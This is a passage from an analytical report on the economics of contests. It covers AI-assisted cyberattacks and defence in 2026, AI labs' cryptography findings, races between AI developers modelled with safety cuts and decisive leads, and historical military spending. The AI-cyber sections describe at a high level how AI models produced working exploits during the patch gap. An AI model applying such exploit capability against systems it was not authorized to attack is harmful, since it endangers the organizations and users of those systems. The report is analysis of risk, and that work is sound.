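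Sharing signals is also less useful when attackers compromise a supplier whose software customers already trust. Bono notes that shared signals cannot stop the initial compromise from spreading. They can only help defenders limit the damage afterwards.

### Many defenders

The formal results cover one attacker and one defender. For a population of defenders, Bono offers economic arguments but does not derive an equilibrium. Bono concludes that organizations spend too much on private protection and too little on sharing what they learn.

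The first argument depends on attackers choosing the most rewarding target. Suppose an attacker can attack only one of two firms, with a 10 per cent chance of success against each. A successful attack would cost the first firm 100 or the second firm 80, and the attacker would gain whatever the firm lost. It attacks the first firm, whose expected loss is 10. If that firm buys enough protection to lower the attacker's chance of success to 7 per cent, the attacker moves to the second firm, where its expected gain is 8. The first firm's expected loss falls by 10, but the two firms' combined expected loss falls by only 2.

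This argument weakens as AI makes attacks cheaper, because an attacker who can afford to attack both firms does not have to choose between them. Protection then reduces the total damage instead of moving it to the other firm.

The case for sharing more information about attacks is stronger. A firm that reports an attack helps everyone who might face the same attacker, but it gets only a small part of the benefit. Repairs to shared software have the same problem. If a repair costs $1 million and saves each of 10,000 firms $1,000, it is worth ten times its cost, but no single firm would pay for it.

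Bono also argues that enough sharing would make elaborate attacks unprofitable, since an attack that touches many systems leaves more signs to connect. The proof largely assumes this result, because it requires such attacks to be profitable without sharing and unprofitable with enough sharing. Attackers with a lot to gain, such as governments, would probably switch to simpler attacks rather than give up.

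### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Their attacks were noisy, so they were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

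Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October. That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but this count, one of the few available, doesn't show how many did or how much damage they caused.

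On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organizations worldwide, including governments and police forces, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a total, so their warnings confirm that the attacks are widespread but can't be used to measure how fast they are growing.

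The capabilities behind these attacks are still improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this a significant step up and urged organizations to install urgent security fixes within hours.

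### The race to repair

Defenders use the same capabilities to find and repair flaws. NCSC head Richard Horne said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. This is compatible with the NCSC's later report, because attackers can attack much more often using only old flaws.

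Making many repairs at once creates additional work. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of critical disclosures in October that brought more people into repair work but strained incident response teams. Some organizations will install the updates within hours, while others will take months.

That delay matters because a published repair also reveals that a flaw exists, so a repair that helps defenders in the long run can briefly help attackers more. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that repairs to the Firefox browser could help attackers before users received the update. An AI model that anyone can download produced working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

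The companies with the best AI models can give defenders a head start by restricting who uses those models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates how far the best downloadable model lags behind the strongest closed ones, which stay under their developers' control. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two estimates agree fairly well, although they use different tests.

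Half a year is long enough to patch a browser, but often too short to patch hospital equipment or industrial controls. The head start is also less secure than these figures suggest, because some attackers don't have to wait for a downloadable model to catch up. The NCSC found that they buy illegally resold access to AI models.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

A weakness in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, could affect a huge number of organizations at once, whereas most cyber attacks succeed or fail one organization at a time.

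Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

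Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaching each of 10,000 organizations. If the chances are independent, it will nearly always breach between 70 and 130. If it instead has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a flaw that lets it breach all 10,000, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. A cryptographic discovery is like the second case, as is a sensor that can find every submarine of the same design.

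The solution is to replace the vulnerable algorithms with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order from June gives the US government much later deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for its most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

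Replacing an encryption algorithm protects future messages but not copies an attacker already has. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If a government intercepts a file in 2026 that must stay secret until 2040, replacing the algorithm in 2027 will not protect that copy. This gives governments a reason to collect large amounts of data before they can read any of it.

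The new quantum-resistant standards may also need to be replaced. Shortly before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of these standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) assessed the research and remains confident in the standards. But Otto (2026) observes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the episode has made the ability to change algorithms quickly a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm.

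The discoveries have not yet given any side a decisive advantage. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. Two companies also found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that no country could count on being the only one to know of such a flaw for long.

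### Spending and losses

The research company Gartner put worldwide spending on security products and services at $193 billion in 2024. In 2025 it forecast $213 billion for that year and $240 billion for 2026. Each figure is a little under 0.2 per cent of world output. The figures exclude the wages of organizations' own security staff and what criminals and governments spend on attacks.

Estimates of losses vary much more. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, or about 0.06 per cent of US output. That total includes frauds in which nobody broke into a computer, but excludes unreported crimes. Research for the British government in 2025 estimated that serious cyber attacks cost the country £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5 per cent of its output.

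In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than a third of the losses Americans reported in all of 2024.

Comparing spending with these losses cannot show whether defenders spend too much, because the recorded losses are those that remain after firms have protected themselves. Gordon and Loeb's limit applies to the losses a firm would expect without protection. If defenders as a whole kept to the 37 per cent limit, spending of 0.2 per cent of output would imply that they expected to lose at least 0.5 per cent of output without protection.

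Ordinary cyber crime seems to put little at stake compared with the whole economy, which limits how much spending it can justify. Broken cryptography or attacks on power grids could put far more at stake. A government might then spend on cyber defence for the same reason it buys weapons, and the losses from past crimes would be a poor guide to how much it would spend.

### Busier, but also less forgiving

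There is strong evidence that attackers have become more active, and reasonable evidence that AI favours them for now. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Much of this advantage comes from the delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix, so faster updates could reduce it.

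It is harder to tell whether AI has made these contests more decisive. Bono's model can't be used to test this because it is a ratio form with the decisiveness parameter m fixed at 1. Nobody has estimated m from records of cyber attacks. Doing so would require knowing how much each attacker spent and how often it failed.

More persistent attackers could still make the defender's effort matter more. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding against a careless organization and a 0.01 per cent chance against a careful one. With 12 attempts a year, the careless organization has an 11 per cent chance of a breach and the careful one about 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, the careless organization will almost certainly be breached, but the careful one has a 90 per cent chance of escaping. The NCSC describes a similar change, in which a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed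 for years can now be found in minutes.

In a rivalry between states, flaws shared by many systems may matter more than the number of attacks. If only one state found a practical way to break a widely used algorithm, it could gain an advantage almost everywhere at once and keep it until its rivals noticed the problem and replaced their systems.

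## The race to build the most capable AI

An AI system that can find weaknesses in cryptography may also be able to find better ways of building AI. This is the main reason some people expect the race between AI developers to have something close to a single winner. They expect a small lead in effort or skill to decide who builds such a system first (decisiveness), and they expect being first to be worth a great deal for a long time (the stake).

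### How a short lead could become a large one

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do the work of AI researchers would speed up its own improvement. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and automated research makes progress ten times as fast. By the time the follower automates its research, three months after the leader, the leader has made 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. The follower is still three months behind by the calendar, but the gap between their systems has grown tenfold.

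Aschenbrenner thinks weapons and industry will accelerate in the same way. He expects automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories to raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technology was in the Gulf War, when Iraq's army was at least as large as the coalition's. If AI improves very quickly, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

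Aschenbrenner also explains how a lead could disappear. China could steal the algorithms, or a finished model, and run its own automated research. It also builds quickly, having added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Writing in 2024, he thought American AI companies protected their secrets so badly that theft would be easy.

### How rivals catch up

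Followers can also catch up without stealing anything. According to Späth (2026) in *The Great AI Game*, the leading companies widen the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, by spending heavily on a new ability. Open-weight models then close most of the gap within three to six months.

Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a better "teacher" model. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about rivals who distil their models, but Späth doubts that they can reliably prevent distillation.

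Followers have been catching up faster. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by December of that year.

Späth concludes that there are two races. Being first matters to the United States and China, while other countries can meet most of their needs with models slightly behind the best. The stake in being first may therefore be large for those two countries and small for the rest.

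However, the AI research newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers of downloadable models see much less of this feedback because other people run the models.

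### RAND's conditions for a lasting lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a lead in artificial general intelligence closes and when it grows. The model has two blocs and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, x, and in how widely they use it, z. Both gaps are in logarithms. After the leader's initial head start has ended, and as long as both blocs have enough hardware, the gaps change according to

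dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

The terms λx and λz are negative if the gaps shrink by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much having better AI increases its use.

Suppose each gap would shrink by itself at 20 per cent a year, so λx and λz are both −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, two equal gaps shrink at 10 per cent a year and halve in about seven years. If β and ρ are 0.3, the gaps grow at 10 per cent a year and double in about seven years. When λx and λz are both negative, the lead grows if

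βρ > λx·λz

A leader can therefore pull away even while its rival is copying it, if it learns fast enough from using its AI.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can also extend its lead by reinvesting. It spends its higher income on more chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and learn more. Let μ be the strength of this reinvestment, and suppose the hardware gap shrinks by itself at 20 per cent a year. The lead then grows only if β is above 0.6 when μ = 0.05, or above 0.2 when μ = 0.1.

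In the fastest route, which Aschenbrenner describes, better AI directly speeds up AI research. This makes λx positive in the model, so a gap in quality widens by itself.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of between 3 and 24 months. The blocs converged in about 21 per cent of them. In 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28 per cent, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. AI sped up its own improvement in 96 per cent of the cases with a 100-fold gap.

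These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The values of λx ran evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60 per cent of the simulations had self-accelerating AI from the start. The upper limit rests partly on a guess that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would never reach the follower. Sytsma also let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence on either. Their product averages 0.25, while λx·λz cannot exceed 0.11 when both are negative, so most simulations were bound to diverge. In the model, catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did get easier, the gap could settle at a large but finite size.

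The result about timing depends less on how often each case occurs. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-accelerating AI, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it.

How long a lead lasts affects spending because it determines the size of the prize. Suppose leading is worth $100 billion a year. If rivals catch up after three months, the prize is worth $25 billion. If the lead lasts for ever and the leader discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, the prize is worth $2 trillion. Equal rivals spend in proportion to the prize, so expecting a permanent lead rather than a three-month one could raise their budgets 80-fold. Making the contest more decisive can at most double what they spend at m = 1.

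### Winning by cutting safety

Developers can also get ahead by spending less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams that differ in capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.75, its AI works with probability 0.75 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.25.

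A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival's working AI gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by 0.01 if the team wins, which happens half the time. At e = 1, the expected gain from the better chance of winning equals the expected loss from the added risk when safety is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent.

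Teams are less careful when they know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety to compensate. At e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.7. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster.

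| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity helps in every column. Real developers know something about their own abilities, so the first column is mainly a benchmark.

### Adding luck to the race

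Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager keep most of this model but let the lower score sometimes win. Their rule is the difference form, so decisiveness is the parameter k. (They call it m, but its values are not comparable with those of m in the ratio form.)

Suppose two equally capable states know each other's capabilities, and e is 0.9. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 0.01 × k/4. Winning instead of losing is again worth e times the safety level, and the extra risk again costs 0.01 half the time. The gain and the cost are equal when

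safety = 2/(k·e)

or safety is 1 if this number is higher. At k = 10 each state chooses 0.22, and the risk of disaster is 78 per cent. Each can then expect a payoff of 0.12, compared with 0.55 if both chose full safety. Neither gains a better chance of winning, so the race uses up 78 per cent of the prize's value without either side spending any extra money.

The next table compares a pair of equal states with a pair in which one leads by 0.5, the same advantage a state would gain by cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.5. The figures follow from the model's payoffs with e = 0.9.

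| Decisiveness, k | Risk between equals | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 4 | 44% | 0.79 | 0.46 | 32% |
| 10 | 78% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 20 | 89% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 54% |

Greater decisiveness raises both risk and spending most when the competitors are evenly matched. When one is clearly ahead, the risk is almost the same at k = 10 and k = 20. At k = 2, such a lead makes the race slightly more dangerous than an even one, because the follower cuts safety to compensate for being behind.

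When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Trager and colleagues simulated races with e = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Public knowledge was safer than each state knowing only its own capability when k was below about 6, and more dangerous when k was higher. Openness may therefore reduce the danger early in a technology's development, when progress is hard to predict, and increase it later, when developers know what to build and are close to finishing.

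The history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern only loosely. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then raised its spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. But by 1942 the United States had also entered the Second World War, which would have made it hurry anyway.

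The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Suppose overall safety is the average of the two states' safety levels, instead of depending only on the winner's. If neither state knows any capabilities and e is 0.9, each then chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower, provided its level was not already at the maximum. Each state benefits less from its own caution because part of the benefit goes to its rival when the rival wins.

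Trager and colleagues take budgets as fixed, so their model cannot predict how much rivals spend. They also assume a single winner. If a follower can build a similar system three months later, losing matters less, which in the model means a lower e and less reason to cut safety.

### How far apart the developers are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia's chart of the index shows the best score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

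Open-weight models are a few months behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, or 7 points, and it later found a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the first months of 2026. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, using a different set of benchmarks, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Chinese models as a group have been further behind. Epoch AI found that they had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

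The length of the lag depends on how one measures it. One can count the months since a closed model first reached the open model's score, or divide the gap in points by the usual rate of progress. At Epoch's long-run rate of about 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is nearly seven months by the second method, instead of four. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines but admits that these can hide a sudden change in the rate of progress.

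The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores may therefore make followers look closer than they are. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, including those behind the December cryptography findings, so the leaders may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

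### From benchmark scores to power

The same gap in scores between two models can have very different military or economic value. An 8-point lead could mean that one model makes slightly fewer mistakes on work both can do, or that only one of them can find a certain kind of software flaw. The second difference would matter far more in a conflict.

Aschenbrenner's argument gives a way to estimate the military advantage from a lead in AI. At a century of progress per decade, ten times the ordinary speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq. A three-month lead equals only two and a half years. For three months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 80 times as fast as usual, and the leader would still have to build the new weapons before its rival caught up. Lags as short as those of late 2026 therefore support his case for military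 dominance only if AI research speeds up enormously or the leader finds something it can use immediately, such as a new method of hacking.

Computing capacity could create a larger gap than model quality. Späth reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union around 5 per cent. If the United States and China had equally good models, the United States could run five times as many copies. Under the ratio form at m = 1, a side that puts in five times its rival's effort wins 83 per cent of the time. But private companies own about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and use most of it to serve their customers. A government would have to buy or commandeer that capacity before it counted as national effort.

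Computing capacity is also harder to copy than a model. A rival can download an open-weight model in hours, but a large data centre takes years to build and needs chips and electricity. The three-month lag is therefore a poor guide to how long America's advantage in computing will last.

### Investment and contest spending

Spending on AI infrastructure has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. The table mixes annual plans with multi-year commitments, so its rows are only roughly comparable. The figures for the Chinese companies and the European Union come from Späth.

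| Spending or commitment | Amount | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, investment planned for 2026 | about $650 billion | 2% of US output |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, AI infrastructure by 2027 | $84 billion | 0.4% of Chinese output |
| European Union, committed to AI "gigafactories" as of July 2026 | €20 billion | 0.1% of EU output |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, July 2025 | up to $0.8 billion | 0.003% of US output |

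The American companies' total is about 0.5 per cent of world output. It overstates spending on frontier AI because it includes warehouses and ordinary computing, but it is still large compared with earlier technology races. Trager and colleagues put the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 per cent of US output by 1944. Governments have promised more than they have spent. Späth reports that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar pledged about $2 trillion in AI-related investment in May 2025, but pledges of that size often take many years to carry out, if they are carried out at all.

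Most of this money is not contest spending. A data centre that provides services people want to buy adds to output, while contest spending only changes who gets the prize. One way to separate the two is to estimate what a developer would spend without rivals. Suppose a company would invest $60 billion to serve its customers, but invests $100 billion because it fears losing them to competitors. By this measure, the extra $40 billion is contest spending. The method is imperfect because a company without rivals might invest too little and charge too much, so some of the extra $40 billion could still benefit customers.

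Nobody has measured how much of the investment in AI comes from commercial demand and how much from rivalry. Commercial demand clearly explains a large part of it. Sytsma cites worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $410 billion a year, though much of that paid for ordinary computing. Rivalry between companies matters too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the bigger risk. Rivalry between states probably explains much less of the investment, since governments pay for little of it directly. They can still encourage private investment through subsidies and easier permits.

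Suppose, generously, that half of the American companies' $650 billion is contest spending between states. That would be 1 per cent of US output. In the guns-and-butter model with equal rivals and m = 1, a country that spends 1 per cent of its output acts as if about 2 per cent were at stake. If governments believed that the race put their entire output at stake, the same model implies that they would spend half of it on the race.

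There are several possible reasons for this difference. Governments may doubt the argument for a decisive advantage, or expect to catch up cheaply if they fall behind. Shortages of chips and electricity also limit how fast anyone can spend. Companies, which make most of the spending decisions, would receive only part of the benefit if their country became militarily dominant. Spending could rise much higher if governments took over more of those decisions. Sytsma's simulations allow AI infrastructure spending of up to 10 per cent of output a year, a level Sytsma compares to wartime mobilization.

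## Military spending as a share of output since 1816

No great power today spends as much as a tenth of its output on its military, but during the two world wars several spent more than half. Over the past two centuries, the military burden, meaning military spending as a share of gross domestic product, has risen and fallen mainly with how much governments thought they might lose.

Britain's military spending was roughly 15 to 20 per cent of national income in the last years of the war against Napoleon, and less than 3 per cent by the 1830s. In the decades before 1914 the European great powers usually spent between 2 and 5 per cent in peacetime, even during the naval race. The United States, which had no strong neighbour, spent less than 1 per cent. Wars briefly raised spending, to about 6 per cent in Britain during the Boer War and nearly 12 per cent in the northern United States in the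 last year of the Civil War.

The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison estimated the peaks below. The first column covers all government spending, most of which was military, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Country | First World War, government spending | Second World War, military spending |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59% (1917) | 70% (1943) |
| France | 54% (1918) | – |
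| Britain | 37% (1916–17) | 55% (1943) |
| United States | 17% (1918) | 42% (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | – | 61% (1942–43) |
| Japan | – | 76% (1944) |
| Italy | – | 23% (1941) |

In the guns-and-butter model, a country never puts a larger share of its output into arms, on average, than it has at stake. Shares above 50 per cent fit wars in which defeat could mean occupation or the end of the state. The United States, which no enemy could realistically occupy, peaked at 42 per cent. Italy doesn't fit, because it had about as much to lose as Germany but never spent more than 23 per cent. Some countries also drew on foreign resources for part of their war effort, as Britain did with American supplies and Germany with plunder from occupied Europe.

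### The Cold War and the Soviet figures

American military spending reached about 13 per cent of output during the Korean War and 9.5 per cent in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. It was about 6 per cent in the mid-1980s and 3 per cent by the end of the 1990s.

Estimates of the Soviet burden are less certain. The official defence budget was about 20 billion roubles a year, which outsiders never believed. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the burden at 6 to 8 per cent of output until 1976, when it raised its estimate to 11 to 13 per cent. It did so because it had concluded that Soviet factories used far more resources to make each tank or missile than it had assumed, not because it had found more of them. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a new official figure of 77 billion roubles, or about 9 per cent of output. By then the CIA's estimates were around 15 per cent, and some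 critics thought the true figure was above 20 per cent.

Much of the dispute over the Soviet military burden was about prices, since Soviet planners set them and could make weapons look cheap. The size of the Soviet economy was also uncertain. A country whose arms are worth 100 has a burden of 12.5 per cent if its output is 800, but 20 per cent if its output is 500.

The middle estimates of Soviet military spending are consistent with the paradox of power, the tendency of a poorer rival to put a larger share of its resources into arms. If two rivals spend the same amount on arms and one economy is 40 per cent the size of the other, the smaller one spends two and a half times as large a share of its output. If the United States spent 6 per cent, the Soviet Union would have spent 15 per cent. This is weak support, however, because the relative size of the Soviet economy is itself disputed.

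### The fall after 1990 and the rise since 2022

Military spending as a share of output started to fall long before the Cold War ended. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) shows that the world's total military spending rose steadily from the 1950s to the late 1980s, but its share of output drifted down because economies grew faster. After the Soviet collapse, total spending fell too, as inflation-adjusted figures in Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) show.

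World military spending has risen for 11 years in a row. SIPRI (2026) puts it at $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of world output. That is the highest share since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026).

| Country | Burden in 2016 | Burden in 2025 | Real change in spending, 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | +11% |
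| China (estimate) | 1.7% | 1.7% | +62% |
| Russia (estimate) | 5.4% | 7.5% | +96% |
| Ukraine (estimate) | 3.7% | 40% | +1,501% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | +118% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% | +207% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% | +120% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% | +61% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% | +41% |

China is the clearest case of military spending growing without taking a larger share of output. Its spending has risen for 31 consecutive years, the longest run in SIPRI's records, yet it took the same share of output in 2025 as it had on average since 2016. The ratio form predicts this pattern and the difference form does not, although one country's record is not enough to choose between them. China's official budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or $250 billion. SIPRI's estimate of $336 billion adds military items that the Chinese government funds outside that budget.

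Military spending as a share of output has grown fastest in countries near the war in Ukraine. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of output by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and the rest for related needs such as infrastructure and cyber security. According to SIPRI, 23 of the 32 members spent 2 per cent or more in 2025. Germany has promised to reach 3.5 per cent by 2029 and now exempts military spending above 1 per cent of output from its limit on government borrowing.

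The White House asked for $1.5 trillion for US defence in the 2027 fiscal year, 44 per cent more than in 2026. Of this, $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. In June, Novelly reported that Senate appropriators doubted such a bill would pass (*'A terrible risk'*, 2026). By late November, Senator Chris Coons thought that Congress was out of time and that the final figure would be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

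The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion. The committee calls this the largest such annual sum in American history in real terms, but it is 3.22 per cent of output, well below the Cold War average. The full $1.5 trillion would be about 4.5 per cent of the same output, close to the share during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

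### Fewer soldiers and more equipment

Armies have shrunk relative to populations even where military spending has not shrunk relative to output. *The Rise and Fall of Armies* (2024) documents this with records of up to 146 countries from 1816 to 2007, and with rougher estimates of European army sizes over a thousand years. Soldiers' share of the European population rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early twentieth century and then fell. Within countries, the share also rises and later falls as income per person grows. Military spending as a share of output shows a clear fall at high incomes only in the data for countries at war.

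The paper explains the pattern with a guns-and-butter model in which people must eat and armies need both soldiers and equipment. Two equal countries fight over a fraction s of their output beyond food and arms, under the ratio form with m = 1.

Poor countries have little to spare for war. If food takes a fraction f of output, and one ignores the cost of soldiers, each country spends

s/2 · (1 − f)

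of its output on equipment. With a stake of 5 per cent, that is 0.5 per cent when food takes 80 per cent of output and 2.4 per cent when food takes 5 per cent. As f approaches zero, the share levels off at s/2, the same result as in the simpler model without food.

Rising productivity also changes what armies buy. A worker who can make more equipment in a day is more expensive to put in uniform, so governments replace soldiers with equipment. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily governments make this switch, at 1.15 to 1.24. At an elasticity of 1.2, doubling income per person multiplies equipment per soldier by 2.3. Once food is only a small part of output, the same doubling cuts soldiers' share of the population by about 13 per cent.

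The war in Ukraine gives striking support to this part of the model. Ukraine's burden of 40 per cent in 2025 is close to the American peak in the Second World War. But the United States had 8 or 9 per cent of its population in uniform by the end of that war, while Ukraine, with about 880,000 people in its forces in early 2025, had between 2 and 3 per cent. Politics explains part of the difference, because Ukraine has been reluctant to conscript men under 25. American plans point the same way as the model. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) allots 52 per cent of the 2027 request to buying and developing equipment, compared with 39.5 per cent of the 2024 budget and 43 per cent in 1984. (The Department of War is the new name of the Department of Defense.)

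The model is less useful for explaining why burdens have risen since 2022. Germany's burden doubled in nine years, and its income grew far too little to account for that. In the model, Germany now acts as if 4.6 per cent of its output were at stake instead of 2.2 per cent, which only restates the change in burden. The cause was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the model takes as given.

Comparing rivals is a harder test of the model. With a small stake and m = 1, a country with twice its rival's output should have a burden about a quarter lower than if the two were equal. In the data from 1816 to 2007, doubling a country's output relative to its opponents' is associated with a burden only 7 to 9 per cent lower, after adjusting for income per person. The paradox of power therefore appears in the predicted direction, but at roughly a third of the predicted strength.

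### Whether military spending prevents war

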